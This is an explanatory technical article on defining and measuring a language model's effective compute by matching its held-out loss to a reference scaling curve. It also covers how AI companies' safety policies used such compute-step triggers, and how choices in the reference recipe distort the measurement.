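# Measuring a model's effective compute by matching its loss to a reference scaling curve

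## What effective compute measures and why it is defined through loss

Effective compute measures progress in language models. A model's effective compute is the amount of computation a fixed training method would need to produce a model that predicts text equally well. A developer can improve a model by using more computation or by using it better, and effective compute puts both kinds of improvement on one scale. Researchers use it to study how fast training methods improve, and some AI companies include versions of it in their safety policies.

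### Compute, loss and the curve between them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Training a standard model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. A small model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or four and a half days on that A100 at full speed.

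Developers have some latitude in how they count training compute. *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting all operations equally regardless of numerical precision, excluding operations repeated only to save memory, and accepting approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

The usual score for a model's predictions is cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.28, about the level of a small model in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among about 27 tokens. The loss has to be measured on held-out text, which the model never trained on, because a model can memorise its training text.

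Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 what people now call the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data. For any compute budget there is a best split between parameters and data, and if one always takes that split, N and D drop out and leave a curve in compute alone:

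L(C) = E + k · C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

This is a power law plus a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above E. With γ = 0.15, that fraction is 29%.

### Why raw compute misjudges a step

Training compute alone is not enough to compare two models, because developers keep changing how they train. A small, well-documented example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a held-out loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyzes the records and puts the total gain at roughly 30-fold. Nearly all of it came from using fewer operations, while everything else, such as faster software, contributed a factor of about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ roughly 30-fold in training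 compute. This figure may not carry over to large models, because some of the techniques probably work only at this size.

Similarly, at larger scale, the research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than its GPT-3, from 2020, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although the two were trained with about the same compute. Better training text accounts for part of such gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports on small models trained with the public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer recipes improved the models as much as using 3.7 times the compute would have, and the newer text improved them as much as using 12 times the compute.

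It is safer to measure the finished model as a whole than to multiply its raw compute by the published gain of each improvement, which overestimates effective compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a set of improvements one at a time, starting from an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but putting all the improvements into one model gave a gain of only 7.9-fold. Similarly, in the experiment on recipes and text, the separate gains of 3.7-fold and 12-fold multiply to 44-fold, but the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

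Effective compute matters to people who want to limit how far each new model advances beyond the last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that capabilities should grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say the government should measure capabilities and adjust its limits to the results. A limit written in raw FLOP would miss gains from a better training recipe, so the compute figure must be corrected for them.

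A developer can calculate raw compute before training starts, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the processors, can check it without learning trade secrets. Heim and Koessler therefore prefer it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Effective compute takes more work to measure, and nobody can measure it before the model exists.

### The definition

Start by freezing a reference recipe: an architecture, an optimizer, a body of training text, rules for tuning, and a rule for splitting compute between parameters and data. Train a series of models with it, from small to large, and fit the curve L_ref(C), which gives the held-out loss that the recipe reaches with training compute C. Now take a model M, whose training compute was C_M, and measure its loss L_M on the same held-out text. The effective compute of M, written C_eff, is the C at which

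L_ref(C) = L_M

The curve falls all the way, so every loss above E that lies in its range corresponds to exactly one C. If the curve is a power law plus a constant, the solution is C_eff = (k / (L_M − E))^(1/γ). Two ratios build on it:

multiplier = C_eff / C_M

increment = C_eff(new) / C_eff(old)

The multiplier measures how much better the model's recipe is than the reference recipe. The increment is the size of the step between a model and its predecessor. It equals the ratio of their training compute times the ratio of their multipliers. One can find the increment without knowing either model's training compute, because C_eff depends only on the loss and the reference curve.

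On a graph of held-out loss against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the reference curve slopes down from left to right. A model with a better recipe lies below the curve. A horizontal line drawn right from its point meets the curve where compute equals C_eff. The length of that line is the logarithm of the multiplier.

As an invented example, suppose the reference curve is L_ref(C) = 1.8 + (C/10²²)^(−0.15) and a developer trains three models one after the other.

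| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Held-out loss | Effective compute (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, reference recipe | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.508 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Model 2, better recipe | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2.350 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| Model 3, same recipe as Model 2 | 6.0 × 10²³ | 2.266 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 |

From Model 1 to Model 2, the developer doubled the training compute, but effective compute rose by a factor of 5.4. From Model 2 to Model 3, training compute and effective compute both tripled. The reference curve is fairly flat here, so small errors in loss cause larger errors in effective compute. If Model 2's loss were 0.01 lower, its effective compute would be 13% higher.

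The agreement in the second step is no accident. Suppose that a recipe needs, at every level of loss, the same fraction 1/m of the compute that the reference recipe needs. Its curve is then the reference curve moved sideways, and on the logarithmic axis the two run parallel. Every model trained with the recipe has C_eff = m · C_M, and for two such models

increment = (m · C_new) / (m · C_old) = C_new / C_old

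The multiplier m cancels out of the increment, so a developer who scales up an unchanged recipe can be badly wrong about m and still get the increment right. Replacing the reference recipe with another whose curve is parallel to it also leaves every increment unchanged, because every C_eff changes by the same factor.

Some real scaling curves are nearly parallel, and others are not. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with one in which they had undone four changes made since 2017. The slopes were nearly identical, though the models were tiny (up to 29 million parameters). The LSTM's slope was clearly different, and when slopes differ, the multiplier depends on scale.

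### Why loss and not some other score

Effective compute could be defined with any score that improves steadily with compute along the reference curve, though, as Heim and Koessler observe, it tracks risk only as well as that score does. The advantage of loss is that it improves smoothly. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, can jump suddenly as models grow, and they stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Near the bottom or top of a benchmark's range, a tiny difference in score would become a huge and meaningless difference in compute.

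Game scores can rise unevenly with compute. In StarPilot, a shooting game, reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more. StarPilot was one of the tasks on which Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained systems that learn by trial and error. They replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance, the least compute with which any model in a uniformly trained family reaches the same score. This is effective compute under another name, and the nearest forerunner of measuring one model against a curve trained for the purpose. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any change of scale that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Loss and perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) therefore give the same effective compute.

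Loss on a given text is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what people care about. It also favours models whose training text resembles the held-out text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* varies the training text, so it rules out comparing models by loss on one fixed dataset. It instead compares average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which makes the results noisier and requires repeated runs. That noise is a serious drawback for a rule about increments in effective compute, where a factor of two may decide whether the rule applies. But using loss leaves open how far models with equal loss have equal abilities.

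### Where the idea comes from

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the images in a standard test. By 2019, the best network could be trained to that accuracy with 44 times less compute, which amounts to a halving every 16 months. This factor is sensitive to the exact target accuracy. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its training had stopped there, the factor would have been 30.

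Hernandez and Brown held performance at the old level and measured how little compute new methods need to reach it. Effective compute, as defined above, is instead the amount of compute the old method would need to reach the new level. The two approaches agree when the curves are parallel. Hernandez and Brown also described effective compute as what it would take to "scale up" the models of 2012 to the abilities of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data "but nothing more clever than that". Because this would be too expensive to do, they suggested extrapolating scaling laws.

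The multiplier's other name, compute-equivalent gain, comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. If a model trained with compute C has the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. Most of the improvements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20, but these were on particular benchmarks and were often lower bounds taken from other people's results. They warned that an improvement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark is less useful overall than five times the training compute, because extra training helps more broadly.

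### An industry trend is a different thing from a measurement

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, brought the idea to language models by way of the scaling law. They replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow with the date of publication Y:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates at which the field gets better at using parameters and data. Effective compute then follows from the product of N_eff and D_eff. Ho and colleagues fitted these equations to about 231 models published from 2012 to 2023, using the models' losses on three standard text datasets. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.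 Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times, though they stress that no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large.

An estimate of this sort describes the field as a whole but is a poor guide to any one model, because it uses the publication date as a proxy for the training recipe. Two models published on the same day get the same multiplier, whoever made them. Ho has since conceded in a newsletter post for Epoch AI that this assumption is "clearly false", and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower. Even taken at face value, the trend is too imprecise for a rule about increments. A halving time between 4.5 and 14.3 months means that a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.8 to 6.3, and this range covers only the uncertainty about the average.

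To measure one model, an evaluator trains the reference models and so knows their compute, training text and tokenizer. The measurement does not depend on the date, and the evaluator needs only the loss on the chosen text from the model itself. The method requires a series of training runs and, for a frontier model, extrapolation beyond them. A frontier model usually has a better recipe than the reference, so matching its loss with the reference recipe would take more compute than the developer used, and hardly anyone will pay for a run of that size with an outdated recipe.

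## What published definitions specify and what they leave open

AI companies adopted effective compute to decide when a new model needs testing for dangerous abilities. Thorough tests are too slow to repeat after every small change, so companies need a rule for how much change requires new tests. Anthropic has published the most detailed definitions, but even with those, two evaluators working separately would not get the same number.

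### Anthropic's definition of 2023

Anthropic (2023) introduced the measure in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to strengthen safeguards as its models become more dangerous. It defined effective compute as roughly the training compute that a model would have needed without any advances in pretraining or fine-tuning methods. Anthropic planned to track this by following how its models' capabilities scale, using measures such as cross-entropy loss on a test set. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It considered testing more dangerous models after every 2x increase.

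Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute. If a model becomes dangerous at effective compute X, the tests should start to give a warning at X/6. In the worst case, a model passes the tests just below X/6, and the developer does not test again until its effective compute has quadrupled to about two thirds of X. Effective compute can then still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches X, which leaves some time to run the tests.

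That margin is small in terms of loss. On the invented reference curve used above, a 4x step from Model 1 lowers the loss from 2.508 to 2.375 and a 6x step lowers it to 2.341, so an error of 0.034 in loss would erase the margin.

The definition does not specify the date from which improvements count. The baseline could be the techniques used for GPT-3, Anthropic's first model, or the last model the evaluator tested. It is also unclear how to measure a model partway through training. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each update) towards the end of training, and the loss drops as they do. An unfinished model therefore has a higher loss than a finished one trained with the same compute, so a curve fitted to finished models understates the unfinished model's effective compute.

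### The definition of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines a ratio instead of an amount. Under this definition, effective compute has risen by a factor of K when a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks has improved as much as it would from training the baseline model with K times the compute. This is the increment defined earlier, with the baseline model as the predecessor.

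This definition is better for a rule about steps because such a rule depends on the ratio. It also makes clear that the measurement applies to the model before post-training. But Anthropic did not say which model is the baseline. If it is always the last model tested, the reference recipe changes with every generation. Multiplying the steps together then won't give the same total as using one fixed recipe if the recipes' curves are not parallel.

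Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets related to the dangers it tests for, such as coding and science. It called this "an open research question" and added that it might replace the metric. The policy doesn't specify the weights, which can determine whether a model needs the full tests. Suppose a new model's loss on code corresponds to a 6x step and its loss on scientific text to a 2x step. Averaging the logarithms with equal weights gives a combined step of 3.5x, which is below the 4x trigger. If code counts twice as much as science, the combined step is 4.2x, which is above it.

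Anthropic kept the 4x trigger from version 1.0 but now measured it from the last model that had gone through a full assessment, so small increases accumulate. For example, two successive 3x increases compound to 9x and require testing, although neither reaches 4x alone. Anthropic had no metric for post-training gains, so it kept a time-based trigger for them but extended the interval from three months to six. The shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

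Anthropic also used effective compute in a stricter rule. Once a model required the next level of security, the company would not train another with comparable or greater capabilities, defined as 1x or more in effective compute, until it had that security in place. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained both this rule and the definition of effective compute. A 1x rule is much easier to apply than a 4x rule. On any one measure of loss, the model with the lower loss has the higher effective compute, so an evaluator can compare the two losses without a reference curve.

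Elsewhere in version 2.0, effective compute has a wider meaning. Anthropic set a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research at two years of average progress in a single year. It estimated that effective compute had grown 35x a year from 2018 to 2024: 4.2x from more training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from post-training. The 2.8x comes from the industry trend that Ho and colleagues estimated, and the 3x is Anthropic's informal estimate. Two years of growth at this rate would be about 1,000x. This threshold therefore counts post-training, though the 4x trigger does not. Without post-training, average progress would be about 12x a year, and the threshold would be about 140x.

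### What replaced the metric in 2026

Anthropic removed the 6x buffer first. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It therefore left the figure out of version 2.0. Measuring a 4x step requires knowing the relation between compute and loss. Setting a 6x buffer is harder because it also requires knowing at what effective compute a dangerous ability will appear.

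Anthropic removed the 4x trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than the ones already covered, but the policy gives no number for "significantly". The same is true of version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July. The term "effective compute" now appears only in the policy's record of past changes.

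The idea still appears in a footnote about the threshold for AI-driven research. In version 3.0, a model would cross that threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in version 3.1 Anthropic changed it to doubling the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". In the footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a year, so the "effective scaleup" is 9x, and double the rate of progress would be something like 81x.

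Anthropic had good reason to fall back on effective compute here, because judging whether progress has doubled requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts of progress. The logarithm of effective compute is such a scale, at least by convention, while "aggregate capabilities" has no unit. Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4, so that progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

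People can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data, the independent evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.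 A threshold defined as a measured step in effective compute would require less judgment, if the reference curve were fixed beforehand.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever there was a "2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". AI researcher Thomas Larsen quotes this line in an Alignment Forum post and points out that OpenAI did not define effective compute. The separate mention of breakthroughs is odd, because effective compute as usually understood already includes algorithmic gains. OpenAI's revised framework, from April 2025, instead calls for tests of every frontier model that the company plans to release.

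In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three companies' triggers of 2x, 4x and 6x are not comparable without a shared reference recipe and text, because one company's 2x could be a larger step than another's 4x.

### Larsen's objection and his alternative

Larsen argues that effective compute is too ambiguous to be useful in such policies. People who use the term often leave out the date, scale or benchmark they have in mind. He grants that Anthropic named a metric in 2023, but the company did not say which techniques count as the baseline or at what scale to measure. It also did not say how to account for post-training techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers, that make the model much better at practical tasks without changing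 its loss.

Anthropic partly answered this objection in version 2.0, which limited the measurement to pretrained models and tracked post-training by elapsed time. It could have answered more of the objection by naming a recipe and stating the range of the curve. Some difficulties would remain even with a more precise definition. Larsen notes that the gain from one recipe to another can depend on scale. If LSTMs stopped improving with more compute, a switch to Transformers could count as a millionfold gain in effective compute, even if the real difference in capability was small. He also expects problems with systems that reason better than their predecessors but recall fewer facts, since a single number would not show both changes.

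Larsen would rather use benchmark scores. A company would run its thorough tests after every 5% improvement on a simple benchmark, such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) or GPQA (difficult science questions), instead of after every 2x increase in effective compute. Such benchmarks cost little to run, pick up gains from post-training, and don't require training reference models. He concedes that developers can manipulate benchmark scores more easily than a count of operations, but he thinks effective compute has the same weakness.

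The proposal is a sensible way to schedule tests, but a company would also have to fix the benchmark and the way it asks the questions, and say whether 5% means percentage points. A five-point gain is a larger step at higher scores. It removes a tenth of the errors at 50% and half of them at 90%, and above 95% the trigger cannot fire again. A company that only wants to know when to test can switch to a harder benchmark at that point. But a limit on the step between models needs a scale that stays the same across generations, which is the main reason to take the trouble of using a reference curve.

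In the discussion under Larsen's post, one reader asked why companies don't use actual FLOP, since the number of operations is a matter of fact. Someone replied that raw FLOP misses algorithmic improvements and that thresholds should track the risks as closely as possible. This is a good argument for correcting raw compute, but it doesn't show that a correction based on loss tracks the risks closely enough. The person who replied also conceded that nobody can predict which abilities a given amount of raw or effective compute will bring, and that a strong ability may appear within a single 4x step.

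### From scheduling tests to limiting steps

Errors in estimating effective compute are more serious when the estimate is used to limit what a developer may do. If a company overestimates an increase in effective compute by half, it tests earlier than necessary. Under a legal limit, the same error could block a model that complies, and an underestimate could allow one that exceeds the limit.

Amodei, and Lifland and colleagues, want the growth of capabilities to set the pace. Anthropic has already paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports. To turn such an aim into a limit on each step, somebody has to choose a unit and say how to measure in it. If the unit is effective compute, the definition must settle seven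 things:

1. The recipe. The definition should describe every part of it in enough detail for somebody else to train the same models. "The baseline model" is not enough.
2. The curve and its range. This means the formula, the fitted constants, the compute of the smallest and largest reference runs, and a limit on extrapolation. For instance, the runs might go from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP, with readings allowed up to 10²⁵.
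3. The text. Evaluators must use the same held-out text and, if it combines several datasets, the same weights.
4. The unit of loss. Loss per token depends on how a tokenizer splits the text, so models with different tokenizers need a common unit such as bits per byte.
5. The checkpoint. The simplest choice is the base model at the end of pretraining. If the rule also applies during training, the definition must say how to correct the loss of an unfinished model.
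6. Post-training. If the figure leaves it out, something else has to cover it, such as Anthropic's six-month clock or a separate set of tests.
7. Revision. Recipes and texts go out of date. The definition should say who may replace them and when, and require measuring at least one model under both the old and the new version, so that steps before and after the change remain comparable.

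## Choosing the reference recipe

A reference recipe has to be a rule that determines every training setting from any compute budget, even for model sizes that nobody has trained yet.

AI companies already work this way internally. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a family of models in which the number of layers fixes the rest of the architecture. Width, the length of the vectors that pass between layers, grows in proportion to depth, from 1,024 at 12 layers to 6,656 at 78. To judge a proposed change, the company trains models of several sizes with it and calculates the "efficiency gain", its term for the multiplier over its baseline.

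### What to freeze

| Choice | What the definition should fix |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The type of network, its components, and the ratio of width to depth |
| Optimizer | The algorithm that updates the parameters, and its constants |
| Tuning rules | Formulas for the learning rate, batch size and weight decay at every size |
| Corpus | The exact text, its order and proportions, and the tokenizer |
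| Repetition | How many times a model sees each part of the corpus |
| Context length | How many tokens a model can look back on during training |
| Precision | The number format for parameters and for intermediate results |
| Split | The number of parameters and tokens for each compute budget |
| Counting | A formula or a measurement, and which operations it includes |

The batch size is the amount of text used for each update, and weight decay steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. The rule for the learning rate also has to cover its warmup, when it rises from near zero at the start of training, and its later decay.

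The recipe needs a rule for repeating data because a small model may use only a fraction of the corpus while a large one goes through the best parts several times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the text helped at first, but too many passes raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models improved again only with about 30 times the usual weight decay, so tuning rules for fresh text can fail badly on repeated text. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, kept repetition the same across model sizes by giving smaller models a proportionally smaller sample of each source, so every model saw its web text once and its code and mathematics four times.

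The usual formula for compute, 6 × N × D, also leaves open which parameters to count in N. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. The embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, is harder to classify. Looking up a token takes almost no compute, but a model also needs a matrix of this size at its output to score every possible next token, and that step takes as much compute per parameter as any other layer. Microsoft AI uses a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. At a width of 1,024, the matrix has 205 million parameters, or 56% of the active parameters in the company's smallest model. In its largest, the share is under 4%. The Frontier Model Forum gives ignoring embeddings as a possible example of an approximation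 within its 5% tolerance. Ignoring them would stay within that tolerance for the largest of these models, but it would miss more than half the compute of the smallest.

An evaluator can also measure the operations. Gundlach and colleagues ran a profiling tool on one batch and scaled up the result. A profiler may count operations that a developer repeats only to save memory. The Forum's guidance excludes these operations, so the definition should specify whether to subtract them.

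It should also rule out measuring compute by training time instead of operations, because the two measures can favor different optimizers. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, with Muon, a newer one that treats each layer's parameters as a matrix. Muon performed better in every main comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better on language models at equal training time because Muon's own calculations took up over half of that time.

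### Tuning rules for untested sizes

The best settings change with size, and a full search at the largest sizes is too expensive. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, worked out which settings need a rule. They varied one setting at a time on models of 130 to 520 million parameters, with different amounts of data. For AdamW, most settings could stay the same throughout, but the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size could not. For each of these they fitted a formula in the number of parameters and tokens:

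h(N, D) = a · N^(−A) · D^(−B) + b

They then ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. On the invented reference curve from earlier, a loss difference of 0.003 corresponds to about 4% of compute.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) fitted rules for the learning rate and batch size to models of up to 108 million parameters. They then used the rules to train a 901-million-parameter model, and its loss lay on the predicted curve.

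Other rules have carried over less well. Xin applied a rule from the report on MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, to models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. At the smallest size, the rule set the product of learning rate and weight decay about five times too high. Xin then fitted a new rule to the two smallest sizes, but at the next size it set the product too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

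A recipe can also take its rules from theory. One widely used set of rules, μP, scales each layer's learning rate with the model's width so that an update changes the layer's output by a similar amount at any width. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, searched for settings at 190 million parameters and used μP, with weight decay inversely proportional to width, to set them for models of up to 1.4 billion. Doubling or halving the resulting settings did not improve the larger models. They caution that μP may need a correction when width varies by more than a factor of 10. That is a wide range, though, because at a fixed ratio of width to depth, ten times the width means about a thousand times the parameters and, if tokens grow in proportion to parameters, a million times the compute.

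Wherever the rules come from, the definition should include a test of them. The evaluator runs a full search at the largest size the compute budget allows and reports how much higher the loss is with the rules than with the best settings found.

### How poor tuning distorts the multiplier

Badly tuned reference models need more compute than well-tuned ones to reach a given loss, so every model compared with them looks better than it is. Research on optimizers has had this problem for years. A new optimizer's speedup is measured against a reference recipe, usually one with AdamW, and many papers have reported speedups of about 2x. Several took their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in those settings made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, so poor tuning of the baseline could account for the entire reported gain.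 When they tuned eleven optimizers with equal care, no speedup over AdamW exceeded about 1.4x, and the largest at 1.2 billion parameters was about 1.1x.

Xin compared two versions of Muon that differed only in whether weight decay weakens during training. When both used the same settings, the version with weakening decay appeared to save compute by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned each version separately, the factor fell to 1.03. This small advantage appeared in all four repeat runs at the smallest size and seemed to grow with scale, though Xin trained only one model per setting at the larger sizes.

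Poor tuning of the new method makes its advantage look smaller. Qiu and colleagues dispute that Muon's advantage fades with size. With their scaling rules, it stayed near 1.4x up to 1.4 billion parameters, but it dropped below 1.1x when they scaled Muon's settings as suits AdamW. Later work has not settled the matter. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again puts Muon's gain at about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, but reports 20–30% for a modified version, with the gap growing as training gets longer. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that Muon's advantage in loss shrinks as models grow.

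Careful researchers comparing Muon with the same optimizer at similar sizes have arrived at 1.1x and 1.4x. An evaluator doesn't need to know which figure is right, but two evaluators who tune the same reference recipe independently might well differ by as much. Small differences in loss are enough to cause this. Qiu and colleagues point out that where loss falls only as the 0.05th power of compute, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute.

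Poor tuning usually wastes a larger fraction of compute in small runs than in large ones, so it doesn't cancel out of the increments as a constant fraction would. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better optimizer settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 in their smallest runs but made little difference in their largest. An untuned reference curve therefore starts too high and falls too steeply. When extrapolated to frontier scale, it is too low, which makes frontier models appear to have less effective compute than they do.

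Suppose the true curve is the invented one from earlier, L = 1.8 + (C/10²²)^(−0.15), and the reference runs extend from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. If poor tuning raises the loss by 0.3 at the bottom of that range and has no effect at the top, a curve through the two end points has an exponent of 0.165 instead of 0.15. Beyond the range, a true 4x step is then measured as 3.5x. A developer who faces a limit on increments could therefore benefit from tuning its smallest reference runs poorly, and this is a good reason to have somebody else tune them.

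### A reference that splits compute badly

The rule for splitting compute C between parameters and data can hurt a reference recipe more than any optimizer setting. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the compute-optimal number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. Developers of GPT-3 and several later models followed this rule. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow roughly as C^0.5.

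Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the older rule costs. They took the law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted as true:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With the best split of C = 6ND, the compute needed to reach loss L is

C_best(L) = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

Kaplan's rule, in the same units, is

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73, D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

Inserting this N and D into the law gives the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule:

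L_K(C) = 1.69 + 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756

The multiplier is the compute spent under Kaplan's rule divided by the compute that the best split would need for the same loss:

M(C) = C / C_best(L_K(C)) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

If the reference recipe follows Kaplan's rule, M(C) is the multiplier of a model that has effective compute C and differs from the reference only in using the best split.

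| Reference compute C (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter, Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter, best split | M(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 193 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 31 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 2.8 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 0.34 | 78 | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.04 | 122 | 46 |

At the smallest budgets, Kaplan's rule produces models that are too small and trained for too long. The two rules agree near 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Above that, Kaplan's rule produces models that are too large and trained on too little text. At 10²³ FLOP, it prescribes 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the best split is 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

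For very large C, the parameter term becomes negligible and only the shortage of data matters, so M grows as C to the power 1 − 0.0756 × 6.512, or about C^0.508. M approaches this rate slowly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the approximation 6.13 × 10⁻¹² · C^0.508 from about 10²³ FLOP, but it gives 3.0 there instead of the full formula's 7.3, and 31 instead of 46 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Such a reference also distorts increases in compute. If a developer who always uses the best split quadruples its training compute from 5.7 × 10²² to 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, its effective compute measured against the Kaplan-style reference rises 11x, from 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Small runs would not reveal this distortion, because M stays between 1.0 and about 1.2 from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP.

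The exact figures depend on the fitted law. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists a second set of constants from an Epoch AI reanalysis that corrected errors in the original fit. With these constants, M is 3.9 at 10²³ FLOP and 17 at 10²⁵, and its long-run growth is closer to C^0.45. The gap still widens, but by 10²⁵ FLOP it has widened less than half as much as under the original fit.

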